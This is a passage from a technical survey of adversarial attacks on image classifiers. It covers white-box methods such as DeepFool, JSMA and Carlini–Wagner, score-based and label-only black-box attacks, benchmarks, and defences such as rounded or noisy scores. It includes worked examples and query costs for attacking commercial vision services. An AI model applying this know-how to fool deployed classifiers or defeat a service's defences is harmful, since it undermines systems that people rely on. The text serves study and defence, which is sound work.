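The class with the nearest boundary need not be the one with the second-highest logit. If one class's logit is 2 below the top logit and the gradient difference has length 5, its boundary seems to be 0.4 away. Another class might be 3 below with a gradient difference of length 10, and its boundary would be only 0.3 away. DeepFool chooses the class itself, so it works only as an untargeted attack, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes.

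On a linear classifier with two classes, DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation in a single step. On a network, it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Suppose that moving a distance d along the gradient changes the score to 2 − d − d², which puts the boundary at d = 1. The slope at the start is −1, so DeepFool estimates that the boundary is at d = 2 and moves there. The label has changed, so it stops, with a perturbation twice as long as necessary.

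### The saliency map attack: few values, large changes

The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), introduced in 2016 by Nicolas Papernot and others in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, keeps the L0 norm small. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class's output with respect to every pixel value. For a target class, the attack gives each pixel value a saliency score, which is high if raising that value would increase the target's output and decrease the outputs of the other classes.

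The score is zero if the target class's derivative is negative or the sum of the other classes' derivatives is positive. Otherwise, it is the target's derivative multiplied by the absolute value of that sum.

| Value | Target's derivative | Sum of the others | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The attack would raise the second value. Raising the third would increase the target's score most, but it would also increase the scores of other classes. The attack would then recompute the table and repeat the process until the classifier outputs the target label or the attack reaches its limit on the number of changed values.

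Few values pass this test alone, so the practical version searches for the best pair of values. On MNIST, Papernot and others report a success rate of 97% while changing 4% of the values on average, or about 32 of an image's 784. The search is much harder on large images. SqueezeNet's 154,587 input values form about 12 billion pairs, and a basic search would compare them all at every step.

### From L-BFGS to Carlini–Wagner

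The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2016 minimises the same kind of weighted sum as the L-BFGS attack of 2013:

minimise (size of δ) + c · (loss for the target label)

The constant c sets the trade-off. If c is too small, the best solution changes the image very little and keeps the old label. If c is too large, the attack may change the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues used cross-entropy as the loss.

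Carlini and Wagner use a margin between logits instead. For a target class t, it is

f = max(largest logit of any other class − zₜ, −κ)

With κ = 0, f is positive until the target class has the largest logit and zero afterwards, so raising that logit further doesn't reduce f. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. This requires a larger perturbation, but the classifier assigns the wrong label more confidently.

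The two-dimensional example shows how the losses differ. The score s is the original class's lead over the target, and the margin loss equals s when s is positive and zero otherwise. For each loss, the table gives the length of the perturbation that minimises the squared L2 length plus c times that loss. The shortest successful perturbation has length 0.4.

| c | With cross-entropy | With the logit margin |
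|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 (label unchanged) | 0.25 (label unchanged) |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.40 |

The margin gives the right answer for every c from 0.16 upwards. Cross-entropy gives it only at c = 0.32, because it keeps decreasing as the target's probability rises, even after the label has changed.

Real networks are nonlinear, so c also affects the margin. If c is very large, the loss term dominates the first steps and can move the search far from the original image. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the whole optimisation for several values of c, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keep the smallest successful perturbation.

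Their third ingredient keeps pixel values within the valid range without clipping. On a scale from 0 to 1, they write each value of the altered image as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 for any number uᵢ. The optimiser can therefore adjust u freely, and every resulting image is valid. A pixel value of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite u, so implementations first move such values slightly inside the range.

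This is the L2 version. For L0, Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they find the pixel that contributes least to the attack and hold it at its original value from then on, stopping when the attack can no longer succeed. For L∞, they found that penalising only the largest change makes the search stall, because the gradient then acts on one value while the others drift. They therefore penalise every change above a threshold, which they gradually lower.

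### Which attacks find the smallest changes

Researchers have often compared a new attack with older ones under conditions that favoured the new one. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks under common rules, using code from six public libraries and from the attacks' original developers. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks, then ran 35 of the better ones on four ImageNet networks.

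Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. For an attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved the budget until they had a range containing the smallest one that worked, then narrowed that range. This took ten runs, so each run had only about 100 steps.

Nobody knows the true smallest perturbation for these networks, so Cinà and colleagues took the smallest one that any of the attacks had found for each image and treated these as the results of an ideal attack. An attack's optimality score is 100% if it matches the ideal attack on every image. Otherwise, the score depends on the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget.

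The two attacks from the end of the previous section show how the score works. Attack A needed 1, 2, 3, 12 and 20 levels for five images, and attack B needed 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 for the same images in the same order. The ideal attack takes the smaller number each time, giving 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, so the comparison stops at a budget of 8. Counting anything above 8 as 8, the averages are 4.2 for the ideal attack, 4.4 for A and 6.8 for B. The scores are

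A: (8 − 4.4)/(8 − 4.2) = 95%  and  B: (8 − 6.8)/(8 − 4.2) = 32%

But B succeeds more often at a budget of 8, so a high optimality score does not guarantee the best success rate at a given budget.

In L∞, a version of APGD that tries several target classes and keeps the best result had the highest average score on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. In L0, the σ-zero attack scored highest on both, with 98.4% and 99.8%. In L2, DDN (decoupled direction and norm) scored highest on ImageNet and tied with APGD at 92.9% on CIFAR-10. DDN follows the gradient as PGD does but adjusts its budget, shrinking it after each step that succeeds and enlarging it after each step that fails.

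Cinà helped develop σ-zero and Rony helped develop DDN, but they have published the benchmark's code so others can check the ranking.

The attacks' designs partly explain their success. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. APGD also did well at finding small perturbations, although Croce and Hein designed it for a fixed budget.

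The older attacks did worse, especially on defended networks. The table gives L2 scores on three of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| APGD | 96.8% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| FGSM, L2 version | 45.5% | 35.9% | 38.6% |

DeepFool changed the label of every image on all three networks. Its 0.9% on the third means that its perturbations there were far larger than necessary, as one would expect of a method that relies on the gradient to estimate a distance. But it used only 81 forward passes per image on the undefended network, while most of the other attacks used about 1,000. The limit handicapped the Carlini–Wagner attack, because most implementations run 10,000 steps for each value of c by default and Cinà and colleagues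 had to cut this number to fit.

Scores can differ more between two implementations of the same attack than between two different attacks. On the undefended network, the Carlini–Wagner attack scored between 95.5% and 96.0% in three libraries, but 84.8% in ART and 65.3% in TorchAttacks. ART computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one, so the attack reaches the limit sooner. BIM, a much simpler algorithm, scored 97.4% in Foolbox and 34.2% in ART. FGSM involves few implementation choices, and its L∞ version scored the same in all five libraries that offer it.

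Default settings caused some of the largest gaps. For L1, the sum of the absolute changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while ART's version scored about 26%. ART starts each run from five random points instead of one, and the extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets.

On ImageNet, APGD scored 97.0% in L∞ in the library AdvLib but only 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. The difference in loss can hardly explain the whole gap, because the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

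No attack averaged 100% in any norm, so even the best ones missed smaller perturbations that some other attack found. Cinà and colleagues suggest combining attacks, as AutoAttack, a widely used robustness test, does. The benchmark's ideal attack is also a combination, so the scores would not reflect an adversarial example that all 102 implementations missed.

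## Score-based attacks: searching with the model's probabilities

All the attacks in the previous section use the model's weights. Many commercial services keep their weights private and return only a list of classes with a probability for each. An attacker can use that list to compute the loss of any image they submit, but not which way the loss slopes at that point. Score-based attacks submit many slightly different images, either to estimate the slope or to search without it.

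The difference between two classes' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so an attacker who sees all the probabilities can use Carlini and Wagner's margin loss without seeing the logits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) based their attack in *ZOO* on this version of the loss and found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability.

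### One pixel value at a time

ZOO estimates an entry of the input gradient by moving one pixel value up and down and comparing the results:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the margin loss, eᵢ is 1 in the i-th value and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. If the loss is 2.00003 when the i-th value is raised by h and 1.99997 when it is lowered by h, the estimate is 0.00006/0.0002 = 0.3.

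Someone with the weights can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass. The finite-difference formula takes two queries per entry, so one full gradient for the pepper photograph would take 2 × 154,587 = 309,174 queries. The twenty steps of Corbino's PGD attack would take about 6.2 million queries.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of queries per iteration by never computing a full gradient. Each iteration picks 128 values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and updates only those values. To reduce the number of values to search on large images, the attack works on a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. If the loss stops falling, the attack moves to a grid of 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. On these finer grids, it samples more often from regions it has already changed a lot, which tend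 to lie near the main object.

The table compares ZOO with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had full access to the same networks and succeeded every time.

| Test | ZOO's success rate | Average L2 length, ZOO | Average L2 length, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| MNIST, targeted | 98.9% | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
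| ImageNet, untargeted | 88.9% | 1.20 | 0.37 |

On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack. On ImageNet, where the target was Inception v3, its perturbations were about three times as long. It ran there for at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries per image, fewer than the 536,406 needed to estimate one full gradient of that network.

A targeted attack on a large network took far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel on which their untargeted attack had failed, and tried to get it classified as a "grand piano". The attack first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. By the end, the probability of "bagel" had fallen from 97% to about 0.6%, and "grand piano" ranked first with a probability only slightly higher than that. The attack failed when they started with the finest grid instead of working up to it.

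The step h is also very small, since 0.0001 on a scale of 0 to 1 is about a fortieth of an 8-bit level. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would receive two identical pictures and return the same scores for both, so an attacker would need a much larger h than the one in these experiments.

### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) is an older optimisation method that changes all the pixel values at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used it to estimate the gradient of the target class's probability F:

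ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The sum runs over n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, whose entries come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The number σ sets the size of the test step. Each bracket, divided by 2σ, estimates the slope of F along one direction. The formula multiplies each direction by its estimated slope and averages the results.

For example, suppose an image has two values and its true gradient is (0.6, −0.3). The slope along the direction (1, −1) is 0.9, which contributes (0.9, −0.9). The slope along (1, 1) is 0.3, which contributes (0.3, 0.3). The average of the two contributions equals the true gradient because two perpendicular directions cover a two-dimensional space.

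A photograph has far more dimensions than an attacker can test, so the gradient estimate is mostly noise. For a linear function of d values, the cosine similarity between the true gradient and an estimate from n directions is about √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d. With 25 directions and the 154,587 values of the pepper photograph, the similarity is about 0.013. Doubling the similarity takes four times as many queries.

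With a fixed number of queries, an attacker can take a few accurate steps or many noisy ones. On a linear function the choice makes little difference, because errors cancel across steps just as they do within one step. On a real network the gradient changes from step to step, which favours more frequent estimates. But if each step is nearly all noise, it pushes many pixel values to the perturbation limit in the wrong direction, and clipping then discards some of the progress from earlier steps.

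Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each gradient estimate, in 25 pairs of opposite directions, and passed the sign of the estimate to PGD. They attacked Inception v3 with random target classes and an L∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 pixel levels. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That median corresponds to 231 estimates using 5,775 directions, for an image of 268,203 values. If the function were linear, an estimate from all 5,775 directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the true gradient. The attack can still succeed because small changes add up over so many values, as they do in FGSM.

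### Square Attack: random search at the edge of the budget

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient. The attack makes a random change to the image and keeps the change only if it reduces the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The label changes when the margin drops below zero.

Under an L∞ budget, the attack proceeds as follows:

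1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour channel of each stripe, choose at random whether to raise or lower the values by ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose a random sign and set the perturbation to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
4. Clip the image to the valid range and submit it.
5. Keep the square if the margin fell. Otherwise, restore what was there before.
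6. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

Each square covers 5% of the image at first. For the pepper photograph, the sides would shrink from 51 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries. As in FGSM, the attack always changes every value by the full budget, except where clipping reduces the change, so it only has to find the sign of each change.

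Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the choice of squares by how convolutional networks process an image. Each filter in the first layer covers a small window, such as 3 × 3 pixels, at each position. Its output can change most when the perturbation alters every pixel in the window. A 5 × 5 square of changed pixels contains nine complete 3 × 3 windows, whereas a line of 25 pixels contains none. The researchers prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most complete windows.

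The proof concerns the largest possible change in the first layer, which occurs only if the signs of the perturbation match the signs of the filter's weights. A filter whose weights add up to zero, as in many edge detectors, doesn't respond to the inside of a uniform patch. Better evidence comes from an experiment on ResNet-50 that varied one part of the design at a time. All the versions fooled the network on every image, so they differed only in the number of queries they needed.

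| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | one per value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

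Grouping the pixels matters most, while a square has only a modest advantage over a rectangle.

The next table compares the average number of queries used by untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the failure rate in brackets. The perturbation budget was 0.05 and the query limit was 10,000. Bandits estimates the gradient from coarse blocks of noise. SignHunter flips blocks of the perturbation between +ε and −ε and gradually makes the blocks smaller.

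| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the random stripes alone changed the label of at least half the images. These figures can't be compared directly with the 11,550 queries for NES, because that attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

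The average query counts include only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on difficult images can seem to need fewer queries than it does. This affects the comparison between Square Attack and SimBA, another random-search attack, on Inception v3 under an L2 budget of 5. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and failed on 7.1% of the images, while SimBA averaged 651 but failed on 35.5%. On the images where Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

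Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it also works on some networks that mask them. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ perturbations, using perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 2. The network kept 59.8% accuracy against PGD with 100 restarts but only 16.7% against one run of Square Attack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack because it can succeed on networks that mask their gradients.

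### Sixteen attacks under the same rules

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested, under the same rules, 16 score-based attacks published up to 2023. The untargeted attacks were limited to an L∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8 levels, and 10,000 queries.

Square Attack was the best random-search method, and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation method. Both change values only by +ε or −ε. MCG was the best overall, and PRGF came close. These are two of five attacks that combine queries with a substitute model's gradients.

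The gap between the attacks depends on the perturbation budget. At 32/255, every attack on ResNet-50 except NES succeeded on all the images, while NES reached 79%. At 1/255, the highest success rate was 31%, reached by both MCG and Square Attack, so the substitute model did not raise the success rate at the smallest budget. NES's 79% is surprisingly low given the 99.2% that Ilyas and colleagues report for a harder goal. They allowed up to a million queries, and the settings may also have differed.

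Newer designs were harder to attack. Zheng and colleagues divided each attack's average number of queries by its success rate, and under most attacks this ratio was higher for ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, while ViT (vision transformer) splits the image into separate tiles and compares them with one another, so the argument about sliding filters does not apply directly to it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ViT was also harder to attack with methods that don't use squares.

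Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to decision boundaries. They plotted the decision regions around three photographs and found that these were large and continuous for the newer networks but fragmented for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Three photographs are weak evidence for a general rule. Similar plots for individual images suggest a simpler relationship: images that needed many queries lay far from any boundary.

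When Zheng and colleagues resized the photographs to between 32 and 400 pixels a side, the attacks succeeded less often on the small ones. A smaller image has fewer values whose small changes can add up. This seems to have mattered more than having fewer directions to search, which should make the search easier.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, build a perturbation from rectangles at any angle that together cover about 1–2% of the image. They report high success rates with few queries, and shorter running times than other patch attacks. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six of the benchmark's attacks to the internal representation of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. In a small experiment in the paper, an NES attack with eight queries per step fooled the target in only 10%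 of runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class.

*TransferBench*, a benchmark of attacks that use several substitute models, found that refining such attacks with queries brought little or no benefit. This is compatible with MCG's first place, because a substitute can greatly improve a query attack even if queries add little to a good set of substitutes.

### Rounded and random scores

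A service can make its scores less useful to attackers without changing its labels, for example by rounding the scores. Suppose the pepper logit is a weighted sum with weights of 0.001 or −0.001, as in the FGSM example, and "bell pepper" has a probability of 0.41. With the σ of 0.001 that Ilyas and colleagues used, the probabilities from the two queries in an NES pair would typically differ by about 0.0002. If the service rounded to two decimals, it would nearly always return the same number for both, and the estimated slope would be zero.

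The attacker can respond by taking larger test steps, but this measures the slope over a wider region. Square Attack already uses large steps. In the same example, its first square would shift the probability by about 0.002, so rounding would hide fewer of its changes.

Random noise does the most damage to finite differences. If each returned loss has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, ZOO's formula turns it into noise of

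√2 × 0.001 / 0.0002 ≈ 7

in the derivative, which was 0.3 in the earlier example. Repeating the queries and averaging the answers reduces the noise, but it would take about 560 repetitions to bring it down to 0.3. The noise therefore raises the price of an attack without making it impossible, provided that each query gets fresh noise.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in targeted attacks on ImageNet networks. RND, a defence that adds random noise to every submitted image, mainly increased the number of queries and reduced the success rate only slightly. Against adversarially trained networks, the attacks used about as many queries as on an ordinary network but succeeded much less often. A third defence, AAA, alters the scores to lead the attacker in the wrong direction, and it sharply reduced success rates without retraining. The defences had the least effect on the MCG attack,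 which lost only 10–15% of its success rate.

*Random Logit Scaling* describes a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random positive factor, which leaves the label unchanged. For the toy classifier from the first section, a factor of 0.5 gives "bell pepper" a probability of 0.63 and a factor of 2 gives it 0.98. An attacker who compares the scores from two queries can't tell whether the score changed because of the perturbation or the factor.

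An attacker who knows how a service distorts its scores may be able to correct for it, for example by reversing a misleading slope. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents a defence meant to withstand attackers who adapt in this way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that an attack that needs more PGD steps to converge also needs more queries.

### Query limits and withheld scores

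A query limit stops some attacks but hardly affects others. A limit of 1,000 would rule out ZOO on large images, but half of Square Attack's untargeted successes on ResNet-50 took 11 queries or fewer. Targeted attacks are much easier to stop this way. Zheng and colleagues raised their limit to 100,000 for targeted attacks because most would not have produced any adversarial examples with 10,000.

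Price also limits the number of queries, though less strictly. Ilyas and colleagues cite a Clarifai image service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, one full finite-difference gradient for an image the size of the pepper photograph would cost about $736. The median NES attack would cost about $22, and a typical untargeted Square Attack would cost nothing.

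Withholding most of the scores also slows an attacker down. Ilyas and colleagues considered a service that returns only the top class and its probability. In a targeted attack, an attacker starting from the original image couldn't see the target class's probability, so the attack starts from a photograph of the target class instead. It then alternates between moving this image closer to the original and raising the target's probability, while keeping the target as the top class. It succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when the service returns all the probabilities.

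The same method worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for a varying number of top labels. The scores did not add up to one, and Google did not publish a full list of classes. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, Ilyas and colleagues produced a picture that still looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. To block score-based attacks completely, a service has to return only labels, without any scores.

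## Decision-based attacks: searching with the label alone

A service that returns only labels is still open to attack. Almost everywhere in the space of images, a small change doesn't affect the label, so the attacker learns nothing about which way to move. Decision-based attacks therefore send most of their queries close to a decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label and the result shows which side of the boundary the image is on.

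To reach the boundary, the attacker starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Gradient attacks instead start from the original and move away until the label changes. Because the decision-based attacker has a mislabelled image at every step, stopping early still gives a successful attack but leaves a larger perturbation.

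### Locating the boundary by bisection

The label changes somewhere on the straight line between the original and the mislabelled image. The attacker can find such a point by bisection, which starts by submitting the midpoint of the line to the classifier. If the midpoint has the wrong label, the attacker continues with the half nearer the original, and otherwise with the other half. Suppose that the original is at 0, the mislabelled image is at 1 and the label changes at 0.3. The midpoint, 0.5, has the wrong label, so the attacker continues between 0 and 0.5. The next midpoint, 0.25, has the original label, so the attacker continues between 0.25 and 0.5.

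| Query | Position | Label | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | correct | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | wrong | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | wrong | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries reduce it to 1/1024 of its starting length. An image of random noise the size of the pepper photograph has an L2 distance of roughly 114 from a uniform mid-grey image, so ten queries would locate the boundary between the two to within 0.11.

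The same search works for any change controlled by a single number. For example, Idika and Akturk list an attack that uses it to find the smallest loss of contrast that changes the label. But bisection only finds where one line crosses the boundary. That point may be far from the original image, and the difficult part is finding a line that crosses the boundary closer to it.

### The Boundary Attack

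Brendel and colleagues presented the Boundary Attack in 2017 as the first effective decision-based attack on deep networks and large photographs. It doesn't use bisection. Instead, it takes a random walk along the boundary:

1. Choose a starting image. For an untargeted attack, set every value at random between 0 and 255, and draw again if the model happens to give the correct label. For a targeted attack, use any image that the model assigns to the target class.
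2. Take a random step sideways. Draw a random number for every value, scale the whole step to a set fraction of the current distance from the original, and correct the result so that the distance stays the same.
3. Submit the image. If its label is no longer wrong, discard the step and draw another.
4. Take a small step straight towards the original.
5. Submit the image again, and keep it only if the label is still wrong.
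6. Adjust the two step sizes and repeat from step 2.

The sideways step is the right size when about half of these steps keep the wrong label. A smooth boundary is nearly flat over short distances, so a short random step from a point on it is about equally likely to end on either side. If far fewer than half of the steps succeed, the boundary curves noticeably within the length of a step, and the attack shortens the step. It lengthens the step if about half or more succeed.

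The attack adjusts the inward step in a similar way, shrinking it when too few attempts succeed and enlarging it when too many do, but Brendel and colleagues set no target success rate of one half for it. If each inward step covers 1% of the remaining distance, 100 successful steps reduce the distance to 37% of its starting value. The steps usually have to get smaller as the image approaches the original, and the attack has converged when the inward step is almost zero.

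### The comparison of 2017

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient attacks, all untargeted. The table gives the median squared L2 length of the perturbation divided by the number of values, in units of 10⁻⁷. The last three columns are for ImageNet networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 250 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
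| DeepFool | 58 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 75 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 56 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Using only labels, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack on four networks, but not on the MNIST network. DeepFool found even smaller perturbations on the ImageNet networks. Coming close to DeepFool was a strong result in 2017, but it would be a weaker one now because newer gradient attacks find much smaller perturbations than DeepFool.

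The ResNet-50 figure of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a typical change of 0.0003 on a scale of 0 to 1, less than a tenth of an 8-bit level. If the change is spread evenly over the image, rounding to whole levels would erase most of it. The comparison therefore measures how close the boundary is, but the images might no longer be adversarial once saved as ordinary files.

Searching with the label alone took many queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used an average of about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while DeepFool used 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes. At the Clarifai price quoted in the previous section, 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900.

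The attack needs that many queries to converge, but an attacker who only needs the change to be hard to see can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture clearly showed a cat, with no visible trace of the dog, but the network still labelled it "Dalmatian".

Targeted perturbations were also larger. On VGG-19 their median was 99 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for untargeted attacks, so a typical targeted perturbation was about six times as long. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the network, reached 57 × 10⁻⁷.

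### Tests on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models without knowing their architecture or training data. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The team chose photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them and reduced them to 100 × 100 pixels. The attack received only the model's top-ranked name, and it succeeded if the model returned a different name or none.

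Both models were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks. A few perturbations, such as those for the Shell and SAP logos, were about as small as those on ImageNet, but most had a squared length per value of 10⁻³ to 10⁻². With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 25 levels out of 255. Brendel and colleagues describe most of the altered images as close to indistinguishable from the originals, with slightly noticeable noise in some. That description seems generous for the largest perturbations, since 25 levels exceeds Corbino's budget of 16.

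The tests showed that the method works on a commercial model when the attacker sees only a name. They are weak evidence of how vulnerable such services were in general, because Brendel and colleagues picked the photographs by hand and showed five examples for each model instead of measuring a success rate.

### HopSkipJump: estimating the way across the boundary

The Boundary Attack discards every step that loses the wrong label, and with it the information that this was a bad direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Their attack repeats three operations:

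1. Bisect the line between the current image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Estimate the boundary's normal at that point, the direction that leads most directly into the region of wrong labels.
3. Step along the normal into that region, halving the step until the label is wrong. The next bisection then pulls the image back towards the original.

To estimate the normal, the attacker adds many tiny random perturbations to the boundary point, one at a time, and submits each result. The attacker then flips the sign of every perturbation that left the label correct and averages them all. This average points roughly across the boundary.

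Suppose the image has two values and the true normal is (0.6, 0.8). The perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) give wrong labels, while (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give correct ones. Flipping the signs of the last two and averaging all four gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true normal. The match isn't exact because the labels don't show that the second value matters more than the first.

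The estimate is much poorer with many values and few queries, but reducing each answer to yes or no accounts for little of this loss. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive a formula that applies to estimates of this kind. For n random directions at right angles to one another in an image of d values, the expected cosine similarity with the true direction is about √(2n/πd). With the exact slopes it would be about √(n/d), as for NES, so the yes-or-no answers keep about 80% of the similarity. For the pepper photograph and 200 directions, the expected similarity is 0.029 with yes-or-no answers and 0.036 with exact slopes.

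The formula holds only very close to the boundary, so HopSkipJump has to locate the boundary precisely. For an image the size of the pepper photograph, each bisection takes 26 queries instead of ten. The test perturbations are also tiny. At a distance of 114 from the original, each would have an L2 length of 0.0007, whereas changing a single value by one 8-bit level gives a length of 0.0039. As with ZOO, rounding to 8 bits would make practically all the test images identical, and perturbations large enough to avoid this would make the estimated normal less accurate.

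The attack starts with 100 queries per estimate and uses more as it goes on. The table gives the median L2 distance between the adversarial image and the original for 100 ImageNet photographs, using a 50-layer ResNet.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
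| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues note that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes, and the 1.2 million that the Boundary Attack needs to converge fully would take about 11 hours. They add that a service could treat a rapid series of similar images as fraud and block it, which gives an attacker another reason to use fewer queries.

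They report that untargeted HopSkipJump matches white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But those white-box attacks were targeted, which is a harder task. Targeted HopSkipJump didn't match them within 25,000 queries.

### Searching over directions

Another group of attacks searches for the direction from the original image in which a wrong label is nearest. If D(θ) is the distance to the nearest wrong label in direction θ, the attacker wants to minimise D(θ). Labels change in jumps, but D usually changes smoothly with θ, so standard optimisation methods can work on it.

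An early version called OPT estimated the slope of D by comparing its values for two nearby directions. Each value needs a separate bisection, so every comparison took tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the comparison with a single query, which submits the image that lies in the new direction at the old distance. If its label is wrong, the boundary must be nearer in the new direction.

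The two-dimensional example from the section on iterative attacks shows why this works. Its score was s = 2 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the label was wrong when s fell below zero. The boundary is 0.5 away in the direction (0, −1).

| New direction | Score at distance 0.5 | Label | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted towards (−1, 0) by 0.1 | −0.14 | wrong | 0.47 |
| Tilted towards (1, 0) by 0.1 | 0.16 | correct | 0.54 |

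The attacker learns only the score's sign, from the label, but that is enough to rule out the tilt towards (1, 0). Sign-OPT tests 200 random tilts this way, adds them up with the appropriate signs and turns θ accordingly. It then measures the new distance by bisection.

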